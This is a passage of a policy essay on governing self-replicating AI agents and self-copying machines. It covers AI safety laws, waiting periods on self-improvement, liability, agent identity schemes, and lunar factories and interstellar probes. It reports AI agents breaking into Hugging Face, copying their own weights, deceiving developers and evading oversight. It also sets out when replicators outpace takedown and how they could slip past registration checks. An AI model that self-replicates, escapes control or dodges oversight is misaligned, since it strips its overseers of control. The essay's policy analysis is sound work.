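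GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* nevertheless finds it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. The research group welcomes the new public risk reports, though these rest largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty seems right but incomplete. A pledge that a company abandons under pressure is worse than none if governments have relied on it. But if competition makes the promise impossible to keep, it affects every other developer too, and the natural conclusion is that someone other than the developers has to set the rule.

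### What the law requires

Several governments have begun to, although most of the new duties concern disclosure and procedure.

| Law or code | Who must comply | From when | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP of training | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
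| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers that choose to sign | Published July 2025 | Set risk levels in advance, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all must report critical incidents |
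| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours |

A 2026 Illinois law adds audits, which would give someone other than the developer a reason to check whether the developer has kept its promises.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. A recital explains a law but creates no duties, so the obligations come from the Act's articles on testing and risk reduction. The Code of Practice gives companies a way to meet those obligations. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess the risk of loss of control, which the Code links to self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models, among other causes.

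California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server and its developer deletes the copy the next day, before it has hurt anyone. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach in which a model takes its own weights. In California, developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though they might still have to report the escape if the model had deceived them to get around their controls in a way that pointed to greater catastrophic risk. Regulators would want to hear about a near miss like this, so the European rule looks better suited to replicators.

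California's rules do cover models used inside the company. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, and their published frameworks must also cover models that get around internal oversight. But the state doesn't decide what level of risk is too high. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation, and lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

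So the legal force of a framework depends on what the company puts in it. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in separate compliance documents rather than in its scaling policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the document California can enforce is weakest on internal uses, where self-improvement would start.

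### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Amodei took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" in September 2026 from the title of a July open letter. According to Diario TI, his September essay lists three steps: AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of development together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

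Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with almost as much access as an employee, much as bank supervisors do at large banks. An ordinary auditor sees what the company decides to hand over, usually after the fact. An evaluator on site could notice that a model has started doing a new kind of work before anyone writes a report about it.

METR's review of Anthropic was a separate exercise, but it shows what such access can and can't do. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but says that publishing the causes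 of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason, and it will apply to nearly every finding about self-improvement. The public will have to trust the evaluators, so it matters who picks and pays them and whether they can take the redacted evidence to a regulator.

The White House has preferred self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is fair because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

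### A waiting period for self-improvement

By the end of November Amodei was asking for binding rules. Under his proposal, as Diario TI summarises it, frontier developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. An agency would also set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei suggests no figures.

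Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. That seems inconsistent with a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which thezvi criticises for overriding so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill at all.

His most specific proposal on self-improvement is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model finished training, its developer could not use it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped design its successor. The rule is also easier to state than a ban on recursive self-improvement, and inspectors would need to know only which model was doing capability research and when its training had finished, not whether a new method was safe.

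Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The same article reports that some lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI instead.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days, also as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These figures probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

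A 60-day wait could also be longer than the time between new models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, applying the wait to each model would keep capability researchers at least one model behind the newest. But the proposed law would cover only a "much more capable" model, so a developer that improved its models in small, frequent steps might never have to wait.

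## The case for relying on security, liability and defence

A ban or a licensing scheme works only on developers whom a government can find and compel. Some people would therefore put most of the effort into securing computers, making companies pay for the damage their systems do, and preparing for replicators that get loose anyway. Some of them think the danger is ordinary and that engineers and courts largely know how to handle it, while others think self-sustaining replicators will arrive whatever governments forbid. The difference matters because defences that can cope with a careless company's software may be too weak against software that nobody operates.

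### The view that the danger is ordinary

Self-copying software is older than the web. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that infected several thousand computers and spread much faster than he had intended. Administrators fixed the flaws it used, a court convicted Morris, and the American government funded a centre to coordinate the response to later outbreaks. If AI replicators pose the same kind of danger as earlier worms, they call for more patching, prosecution and coordinated defence.

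In *The 'War Games' problem*, Deven Desai, a technology-law scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws on a 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game to win and tries to launch real missiles. Desai says computer scientists have long understood the danger of giving an AI agent a goal without controlling what it can do. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, needs permission to read them but not to rent servers. Least privilege is a particularly good protection against replication, because a copy needs somewhere to run and a way to get there, and withholding either one is enough to prevent it.

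Calling systems "rogue" shifts blame away from their operators if the systems did what the operators left them free to do. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to this language in the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen and her colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the environment it ran in and managers' decisions, risk building OpenAI's defence for it.

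They are probably right about the blame, but the company may still have been unable to keep control, just as the owner of a dam can be responsible for a flood that no engineer knew how to prevent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the broadest version of this view in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their main answer to catastrophic risks was resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They thought drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse. For example, restricting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. *AI as Normal Technology* also lists many ways to control a system besides giving it good values or having a person watch it, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt it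 automatically, and mathematical proofs about what its software can do.

The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In September, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they no longer think it is enough to apply old security methods to a new kind of software. They say control of increasingly capable agents is "not a solved problem", and they want more research into it, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They expect an extra dollar to do more good when spent on control than on alignment, which tries to give models the right aims.

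They also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cyberattack.

They still believe that warning signs appear before serious harm. The misbehaving agents attracted wide publicity while they were far from causing disaster and bad at hiding their traces. That's encouraging, but an agent that hid its traces well wouldn't be among the known cases, so the evidence shows only that some warnings come early.

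The case for relying on security, liability and defence doesn't depend on believing that AI is normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, calls that premise deeply wrong but argues that the conclusions may be correct, because adversaries will speed up their attacks and slowing down the development of defences would be too dangerous.

### The view that replicators will come anyway

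Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a related argument in *On the Loose*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were rogue, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power. A sovereign agent pays for its own computing, and its weights aren't in any single place where a person could shut it down.

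Ball thinks such agents are inevitable. Some might escape during training or testing, and others might break away from ordinary commercial use. People, some of them well funded, have also told him they intend to release swarms of these agents deliberately. He concludes that no regulation will prevent such agents, and that a ban on publishing model weights might even deprive defenders of useful tools.

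He borrows the idea from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper whose authors include the computer scientist Dawn Song. They define a self-sovereign agent by four characteristics:

- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
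- Distributed presence, in Ball's wording, or persistence in theirs: it can move, copy or restart itself on different companies' computers, so that no single company can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

Ball describes operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do, which is a stronger claim. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue goals set by a developer and don't rewrite them. If somebody told an agent to earn money and stay running, then walked away, that agent could have all four characteristics without ever disobeying anyone.

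The paper describes a progression from ordinary tools to full independence. A self-funding agent has to satisfy

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week. Its host can still switch it off, however much money it has. It escapes that limit when it can start new copies faster than other people remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as

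λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If λ_spawn and λ_takedown are both rates per copy, an average copy survives for 1/λ_takedown and makes λ_spawn/λ_takedown new copies in that time. That ratio is the reproduction number R, so the condition is that R must be above 1. At the last stage, the agents also change their methods when defenders change theirs.

When Qu and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2026, an agent's income seemed barely enough to cover its running costs. The paper cites one model with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a full week, and a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If one agent had both that income and that running cost, it would have had about $32 left for servers, tools and mistakes, and for saving towards a copy of itself. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, such as architectural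 design, one of the leading agents succeeded at 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, but this argument depends on how agents' revenue compares with their costs, and Qu and colleagues knew of no thorough test that measured the two together.

Ball says he is uncertain about the economics too. He expects agents to compete with one another until online piecework pays only enough to keep them running, and he guesses that many would turn to crime for better margins. He calls the cost of computing the only built-in limit on their replication. A replicator that steals computing time avoids that cost, so the limit depends on the security of computers large enough to run the model. Experts still disagree about how easily a model could get onto such computers.

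Qu and colleagues often consider an agent that runs on a model provided by a commercial service, while Ball considers one that carries its own model weights. The company running the commercial model can cut off every copy of the agent that uses its service, even if the agent can copy its software freely. An agent with its own weights doesn't depend on such a supplier, so a defence that works well against today's experiments may fail against an agent built on published weights.

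If replicators are inevitable, that is a good reason to prepare defences but a weaker reason to abandon rules. Qu and colleagues reply to people who trust in central control that it "affects prevalence, not existence", but prevalence is a large part of what defenders care about. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out, and a ban that prevents half the releases prevents roughly half the damage. If R is well above 1, a single successful release can undo the effect of a ban that stopped all the others, so the ban has only delayed the damage. The disagreement with supporters of prohibition depends largely on which case will apply to replicators and on how useful the delay would be.

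### Making it harder to spread

Qu and colleagues suggest changing the environment where agents operate. Companies could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, add costs to fully automated participation, and require a human check in sensitive places. The defences below similarly make copies harder to produce or quicker to remove.

Cheap connected devices are an obvious place to start improving security. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, which its operators used to overwhelm websites with traffic. Manufacturers can prevent much of this by giving every device its own password and supplying automatic security updates for a stated number of years. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 2024. A legal minimum makes sense because buyers rarely pay extra for security that mostly protects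 other people.

A camera can't run a large AI model, but a replicator could use it to disguise where its traffic comes from, or could write a small conventional worm to run on it. New rules also do little about old devices that stay plugged in after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

Identity checks could be required for buyers of computing power, which large models can't run without. A provider would have to identify anyone renting a powerful server, keep a record and refuse those it couldn't identify. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the economics essayist Sonia Pearson and a co-author call computing the clearest place to start requiring credentials.

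The earlier replicator, whose copies each made four attempts, had an R of 1.32. Suppose each attempt is an application to rent a server. If half of the applications now go to providers that always refuse unidentified customers, R falls to 0.66 and the outbreak dies out. But if the software learns which providers don't check and applies only to those, R returns to 1.32. Partial coverage works only while the replicator can't tell which providers check, or while the lax ones have too little capacity to matter.

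Pearson and her co-author also note that agents could evade registration by using stolen credentials or privately owned hardware, or by paying people to open accounts for them. They admit that registration would mostly catch agents inclined to obey the law anyway. It would still help against the others, because each provider that complies makes operating outside the legal market more expensive.

### Identifiers for agents

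An identifier would let a website or bank know which agent it was dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes IDs for individual running agents, linked to facts about them, such as certificates of what each agent is authorised to do. In practice, an owner would register the agent and receive a digital credential, which the agent would present when using a service and the issuer could cancel after misconduct. The columnist John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), compares this with the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

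Engineers are already working on standards for identifying AI agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the subject kept coming up at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She asks what identification would mean for the people agents act for. A permanent identifier could help a victim trace an attack, but it could also let companies follow everything a person's assistant does.

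Estonia plans to give AI agents identity codes. Peeter P. Mõtsküla, in *AI agents need collars, not passports*, thinks this is the wrong emphasis, because a code identifies the agent that acted but not who is liable. He would require a sign that the user is an agent, a limited permission that the owner can revoke, and a link to the person or company responsible. His model is Roman law, under which an owner who appointed a slave to run a business or a ship had unlimited liability for the results.

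Replication makes this harder. If an agent copies its credential along with itself, a service can't tell the copy from the original. Requiring a fresh credential for every copy would let the issuer limit the number of copies, much as a permit under a prohibition would. This advantage holds only with services that turn away agents without credentials, because an escaped agent has no reason to join the system voluntarily.

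### Making somebody pay, and sharing what went wrong

A company that expects to be liable for damage its agents cause has a financial reason to restrict them beforehand. Insurance can make the company pay for risky practices before any accident, since an insurer can charge more if the company keeps poor logs or gives its agents broad permissions. But insurers depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. A replicator that exploits one common flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week, and insurers may respond by excluding the event that most needs cover.

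Companies also can't insure agents whose owners are unknown. The legal scholar Eric Alston proposes requiring such agents to deposit money as a bond before they receive a credential, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). The marketplace would hold the deposit, take it automatically when certain events occurred, and use the same credential to exclude the agent. Some blockchain networks and high-volume commercial marketplaces already run parts of such a system. Alston thinks that immediately losing money it controls would influence an agent more directly than a lawsuit years later. He doesn't name an ideal amount, because capable agents would adapt to whatever rule he chose.

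Shared incident records would help defenders remove copies sooner. A company that found a replicator on its servers would share the software's identifying features and the accounts that had paid for it, so that other companies could search their own systems. Halving the time each copy survives would halve R, as would a perfect identity check at half the providers. European and Californian law already requires reports, but these go to authorities, who would need to pass on the useful parts quickly.

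These two measures conflict somewhat, because a company that expects a lawsuit will want to say as little as possible about what went wrong. American aviation partly avoids this problem by letting pilots report incidents in confidence to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI companies could have similar protection for prompt reports, as long as they still had to compensate victims.

### A replicator with no owner and no assets

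Pearson and her co-author call an agent untethered when nobody can practically trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold accountable. Its creator may be dead, beyond the reach of the courts, or hidden behind a shell company. A chain of agents may also be too long for anyone to connect the last one to whoever started the first.

Suppose an anonymous programmer modifies a published model and releases it as a replicator. Copies spread to rented servers and hijacked office computers. One of them destroys a clinic's records, at a cost of $2 million, and investigators find neither the programmer nor any money. The clinic would look for somebody else to sue. Laws differ between countries, but its chances would look roughly like this:

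| Possible defendant | The claim is strongest if | The claim probably fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | It released a defective product or ignored a clear danger | It took reasonable care, or later changes to the model broke the link to the harm |
| Company hosting a copy | It skipped a required identity check or ignored warnings | It had no duty to check, or a stolen identity deceived it |
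| Owner of a hijacked computer | A business ignored a specific warning about a serious flaw | The owner was an ordinary victim of the same attack, or has no money |
| The replicator | The law made it a legal person and it held assets | It has no legal personality, or nothing to seize |

Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains that AI has no legal personhood in the United States, so a court must attribute an agent's acts to a person or company. Courts have begun to consider developers' liability. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a Florida judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The decision didn't establish that the developers were liable. The case also concerned a company running its own product, which is much easier to connect to the harm than a published model that strangers have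 altered.

Investigators may be able to find a defendant by tracing an agent's payments, even if they can't trace its software. Qu and colleagues expect early self-sovereign agents to share a wallet with their developer or send back part of their profits, because developers will want a return. If each copy of an agent keeps its own money, there are no such payments to trace, and this arrangement also makes the agent most independent.

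*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes a further difficulty with agents on decentralised networks, where the infrastructure itself can prevent anyone from overriding them. Responsibility is then spread among many participants, and possibly none of them did enough to be held liable. The clinic cannot win compensation if the programmer stays hidden, the developer was careful, the hosts had no duty to check and the owners of the computers were victims themselves.

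Giving the replicator legal personality wouldn't solve this problem. Qu and colleagues consider a limited form that would let a court fine an agent or order it to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could shield the people behind the agent from liability, and prefer powers to freeze the agent's funds while those who enabled or profited from it remain liable. But this replicator has no funds. Even if it had posted a $10,000 bond, the clinic would recover only half of one per cent of its loss.

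The bond might not deter a replicator either. Pearson and her co-author observe that the entity that makes a decision may not be the one that loses the money. The problem is worse with a replicator, because one copy can do the damage while another loses its deposit and the rest carry on. The two also discuss a proposal to treat an unregistered agent like a stateless ship, so that every law-abiding provider may refuse to serve it. That could help deprive the replicator of computing power, but removing it from servers abroad would require cross-border police powers.

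This case is harder for people who think the danger is ordinary, because their remedy relies on an operator and here there is none. People who expect ownerless replicators predicted such cases, but the clinic still has to pay for its records. A compensation fund could cover these costs. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Companies that rent out powerful servers could finance a similar fund for victims of replicators, with lower contributions from those that check their customers.

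## The case for building self-replicating industry

Some engineers want to build self-replicating machines, preferably on the Moon, because launching mass is expensive. A company that wants a thousand lunar factories would normally have to launch all of them, but it would need to launch only one if that factory could build the rest from local rock.

NASA examined the idea in a 1980 summer study. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the plan for a self-replicating lunar factory in *Replicating Systems Concepts*, and Freitas described a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". The study's chapter on *Feasibility* warned that this would be "a tremendously complicated and difficult task". Later advocates have been more confident. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) argues that starting a robotic lunar industry is now affordable, and that the industry would then spread across the solar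 system "at no further expense to the Earth's economy".

Energy is the product that advocates of self-replicating industry favour most. Solar power satellites would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. In *Lunar-Based Self-Replicating Solar Factory*, Lewis-Weber (2017) accepts that their electricity would cost more than power from fossil fuels once launch and transmission are included, and proposes building the satellites on the Moon instead. That would avoid most of the launch cost, but not the cost of transmission and receivers on the ground.

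### Ellery's economic analysis

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, estimates in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017) that a prototype self-replicating machine would take six years and $12–15 million, and a version fit for the Moon another two or three years. His later lecture, *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (2021), adds $7.5 billion to launch a single 10-tonne factory. He measures the benefit as productive capacity, meaning the number of factories that eventually exist and what they could make.

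Ellery thinks the usual way of judging investments is unfair to long projects. Accountants discount future income because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The net present value of a project is

N = Σ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) / (1 + d)ⁱ

where Bᵢ and Cᵢ are its revenue and costs in year i, and d is the discount rate. At 10%, Ellery's benchmark, a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth about 15 cents now. An ordinary factory earns roughly the same amount every year, so its distant income hardly counts. But a replicator's capacity grows. If each factory makes k copies per generation and keeps running, one factory becomes

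(1 + k)ᵐ

factories after m generations. With two copies each and 13 generations, that is 1,594,323. (Ellery's 2017 paper says two million, but that figure adds up the totals for every generation and so counts the surviving factories repeatedly.) If a generation takes six months, the whole process takes six and a half years.

Ellery is right that such growth would far outpace discounting. The number of factories grows ninefold each year, while a 10% discount rate divides the value of each by only 1.1. Even if the number took eleven years to triple, it would grow slightly faster than the discount rate.

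The growth figure is optimistic because it requires every factory to finish two copies in six months. If each finished only one, there would be 8,192 factories after six and a half years, and it would take ten and a half years to pass 1.5 million. The formula also counts factories rather than income, and a million factories making power satellites can't all sell them at the price the first one got.

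Ellery's launch price, $750,000 per kilogram, looks high too. SMAD (2025), in slides for a space-engineering course, gives about $80,000 per kilogram to reach the Moon and suggests this could fall to $1,600. Cheap launches make a replicator cheaper to start but also less necessary. The table applies each price to 10-tonne factories. The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that every factory built on the Moon needs 1% of its mass from Earth.

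| Launch price per kg | Launching one factory | Launching 1,000 factories | Imports for 1.6 million factories built on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 trillion | $120 trillion |
| $80,000 | $800 million | $800 billion | $13 trillion |
| $1,600 | $16 million | $16 billion | $260 billion |

At the lowest price, a customer could launch a thousand ordinary factories for about twice what Ellery expected to pay for one. Replication makes sense only for somebody who wants far more than a thousand factories, and at that scale even small imports become the main expense. In his lecture, Ellery puts the eventual cost at less than 50 cents per kilogram of capacity, but he gets this figure by spreading the cost of the first launch over all the later factories. It excludes imports, although his design needs salt from Earth, much of which it would recycle.

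Lunar rocket fuel faces a similar objection, that cheap launches from Earth will undercut it. The planetary physicist Philip Metzger has disputed this, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Lunar-derived propellant fueling a cislunar economy may be competitive with Earth*. Fuel is a simpler product than a factory, so showing that lunar fuel can compete would do little to prove the case for self-replicating industry.

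Ellery relies on spin-offs to cover the years before any factory reaches the Moon. He suggests 3D-printed motors, reaction wheels that turn small satellites, and eventually whole spacecraft printed on the International Space Station. He concedes that his printed motors would at first perform worse than ordinary ones and sell only in niches. Investors were not persuaded, and he concluded that the work was too far from the market and would need government money. The investors probably doubted that the first factory would work, since a 10% discount rate barely matters beside ninefold growth. His forecast implied a prototype by about 2023. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery, 2024) reports printed electric motors and experiments on getting aluminium from imitation lunar soil, which are steps towards a replicator. By then he expected the 10-tonne seed to grow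 to 100 tonnes before it made its first copy.

### Lunar factories and computers in orbit

Most current plans for industry in space don't need replication. *OuterSpace and AI* (2026), an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that several American and Chinese firms have signalled plans for large computing platforms in orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, which was to begin with two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Companies would build these machines on Earth and pay to launch each one.

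Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist project is closer to what Ellery wants, since it aims to make solar cells from lunar soil. But equipment that makes solar cells is a replicator only if it can also make more of that equipment. Likewise, the lunar satellite factories that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described in February 2026 would be replicators only if they could also make more factories. Musk has also talked of a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which would involve replication if its factories could build more factories, whether or not people lived there.

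Orbital data centres could still make software harder to control, because nobody could walk in and unplug a machine that an AI program had copied itself to. The operators could cut off the machine's communications or switch it off remotely, unless the program had taken over the controls.

### Tipler's argument from an empty solar system

The longest-running dispute about self-replicating machines in space is about alien probes, which nobody has ever seen. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that a civilisation whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, added replication to the argument in 1980. *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), a Catalan translation of his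 paper, argues that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist.

1. A species that can communicate between the stars by radio also has rockets and computers at least comparable to ours.
2. It will eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence that can make anything, including a copy of itself.
3. It will send a few of these machines to nearby stars, where they will build more from asteroids and comets and send those onwards.
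4. Even with the rockets of 1980, the probes will reach the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small part of its roughly ten-billion-year age.
5. No probes are here, so no such species exists in the galaxy.

The timing is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose that stars are five light years apart, and that probes travel at a twentieth of the speed of light and take a century to copy themselves. Each hop, including copying, then takes 200 years, so crossing 100,000 light years takes four million years. The conclusion would hold even if replication were far slower.

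Tipler's cost estimate is less secure. He expected exploring the entire galaxy to cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. That pays for three slow probes at up to $1 billion each, with the extra ones included in case of failure. The estimate includes little for inventing a machine as intelligent as a person, because he assumed that a species would want such machines for other reasons.

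Tipler also had to show that somebody would send the probes. In his later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he assumes that an intelligent species will inevitably leave its planet and never stop expanding. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) offers motives, including curiosity, fear of rivals and the eventual death of every star. None of these makes expansion inevitable, but Tipler's conclusion requires only that one species with a long enough head start act on one of them.

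No one has shown that the solar system is empty of alien probes. Ellery suggests searching the Moon for buried artefacts and chemical traces of old nuclear reactors, which would be pointless if existing surveys had settled the question. Freitas, who designed a self-replicating probe, calls the argument from absence a "sophism" in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985).

### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. According to Ellery, they argued that self-replicating probes would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations, reach a population of around 10⁴⁷ and then cannibalise one another. Sagan thought a responsible civilisation would foresee this and send only signals. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024), Ellery says this view assumes that copying must lead to evolution and that evolution would take the probes out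 of their makers' control.

The figure of 10⁴⁷ can't be right as a forecast, because even at 30 grams each, that many probes would weigh about a thousand times as much as the Milky Way. Growth would also slow once the probes had used the material around one star, since the next star would be years away. They could still threaten anyone living near it.

The problem is also serious on a local scale. If Ellery's 10-tonne lunar factories doubled in number every six months, they would in theory outweigh the Moon within 32 years. Shortages of power and scarce elements would stop them long before that, but they could still occupy the best sites and strip the most useful deposits.

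Prudence has a serious weakness as an explanation for the missing probes, because a single reckless civilisation could fill the galaxy with them. But that is no argument against being prudent, since people deciding whether to build a lunar replicator have to judge whether they could control it, whatever explains the missing probes. If anything, the possibility of one reckless builder is an argument for common rules.

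### Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extend Tipler's argument to other galaxies. They imagine a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

Fixed launchers in the Solar System would give each probe its initial speed, and most of its launch mass would be fuel for slowing down. A probe travelling at half the speed of light and braking with nuclear fission would weigh 35 tonnes at launch. At 80% of the speed of light, with fusion, it would weigh 15 tonnes, and at 99%, with antimatter, 5 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to start colonising the reachable universe.

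That amount of energy is small only compared with a star's output. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and at that rate it would take some 13 billion years to consume as much. Armstrong and Sandberg would get the energy from a swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury's material. They estimate that taking the planet apart would take 31 years, according to a reader's summary by Interweave Consulting (2015). The expansion would therefore start with an enormous automated industry in our own solar system, and people would face the problem of controlling it before any probe left.

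The result also depends heavily on the assumed replicator mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tons as an upper limit, based on Freitas's 1980 probe. Braking fuel and launch energy both rise in proportion to the replicator's mass, so a 500-ton machine would need about 11,000 years instead of six hours. The project would no longer be modest, though a civilisation with that much time might still accept it.

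Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering rests on two assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Both are plausible over the few millennia they have in mind. The assumptions support the claim that small replicators are possible in principle, but they don't help an investor judge whether one could work by 2040.

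### What the advocates would do about a faulty design

Ellery accepts that replicators need limits. He would use error-correcting codes, which add redundant information to a machine's instructions so that it can find and repair errors. Spacecraft already protect their memory this way, so the codes are a good answer to the fear that the instructions would gradually mutate. By his count, a probe's design would need to survive only 23 generations of copying to spread through the galaxy.

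Error-correcting codes don't answer the objection that one bad design would be copied without end, because they would perfectly preserve any mistake in the original instructions. At Ellery's rate of threefold growth every six months, a flaw that showed up only after two years of operation would by then be in 81 times as many factories. He points out that operators could upload improved designs to old factories. This would let them correct the fault everywhere, provided the factories still accepted instructions, but operators could also send a new mistake to every factory over the same connection.

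Ellery proposes to prevent endless copying with a cap on the number of generations, modelled on the limit to how often many living cells can divide. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), he describes a counter that would degrade the machine's memory when it reached the limit. The protection this gives depends on the number chosen. On his lunar growth figures, a cap of five generations would allow 243 factories, but a cap of 13 would allow all 1.6 million. A mission to the whole galaxy would need far more machines. At the same rate, 24 generations would give about 280 billion probes, roughly one for every star.

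Ellery would also make lunar factories depend on salt from Earth. Salt supplies the sodium and chlorine needed for some of their chemical processing, so people could stop the factories' growth by ending the deliveries. But his table of substances in lunar soil includes about 50 grams of chlorine per cubic metre. A factory that could improve its own methods might find a way to collect it, even if one with fixed instructions could not. Its owner would have a financial reason to help, because imports are expensive.

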